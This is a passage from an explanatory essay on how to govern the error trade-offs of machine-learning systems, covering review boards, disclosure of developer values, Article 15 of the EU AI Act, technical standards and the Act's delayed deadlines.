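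Review boards also have weaknesses. Their members are usually unelected, so the political objection to engineers applies to them too, though a board can include patients or former defendants and publish its reasons. Johnson mentions a worry that the existing boards may threaten academic freedom. A review before release would not have caught the change in Durham's error rates, which came from new crime patterns, so a board would need the power to recall a program for review.

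Boards and voters can judge only what they know about, which is a reason to make companies disclose the values in their software. The philosopher Rune Nyrup, who examined this idea in 2022, distinguishes disclosing the values that led developers to their design from disclosing how the finished system may affect things people care about.

Explaining past choices works best when developers are explaining how they defined the problem. A company might disclose that it identifies good employees by their sales figures because these are easy to measure. Job applicants would then know that the program ignores teamwork. Developers can also disclose that they gave false negatives ten times the weight of false positives. But, as with the use of health costs to measure illness, these disclosures don't reveal faults in the recorded labels. Finding those faults requires independent evidence.

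Machine learning can also produce effects that its developers never considered. One program for classifying skin lesions learned to associate rulers with cancer, because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside malignant lesions when photographing them. An honest statement of the developers' values would not have revealed this problem. Nyrup thinks that developers should test for a system's effects as well as explain their intentions, but warns that some effects may be too subtle to notice in advance.

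Disclosure is still useful because without it, a review board can't tell whether a company chose a tolerance or left a default in place. But publishing how errors are weighted doesn't justify the weighting, and a patient who learns that a hospital counts a missed tumour as only twice as bad as a false alarm may have no other hospital to go to.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their working lives. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit, policing and border control. "Accuracy" has a looser meaning in the Act than the engineering sense of the share of correct labels, and companies may use whichever measures suit the system.

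Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and no ratio for weighing false positives against false negatives. The provider, the company that develops the system, first decides what level of accuracy is appropriate. It has to consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and state the accuracy levels in the instructions. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also checks its own compliance. National authorities can investigate later, and courts can interpret the requirements.

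These rules make the company write down a judgement it might otherwise never have made, and they give customers figures to compare with those of other products. But the state of the art is only a limited guide to what is appropriate. The best available program may still be too unreliable to use. The clinic's strict and loose rules come from the same model, so they are equally advanced, but they differ in which patients the clinic would rather get wrong.

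The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed technical standards for high-risk systems. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard would be a convention of the sort Wilholt describes, since companies, customers and regulators could rely on the same tests without examining each developer's values. A standard can specify how to measure false negatives and how to report results for different groups, but it can hardly set one acceptable false-negative rate for exam marking, loan applications and border checks. If it set rates for particular uses, the political objection would apply to the committees that write it, which draw heavily on experts from industry.

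The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, now have until 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated, also puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

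The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time. The delay gives the standards committees longer to settle how companies should measure errors. When the duty takes effect, a company that sells software for screening job applicants will still have to decide for itself how many good candidates the software may wrongly reject, and be ready to defend that number to a regulator.
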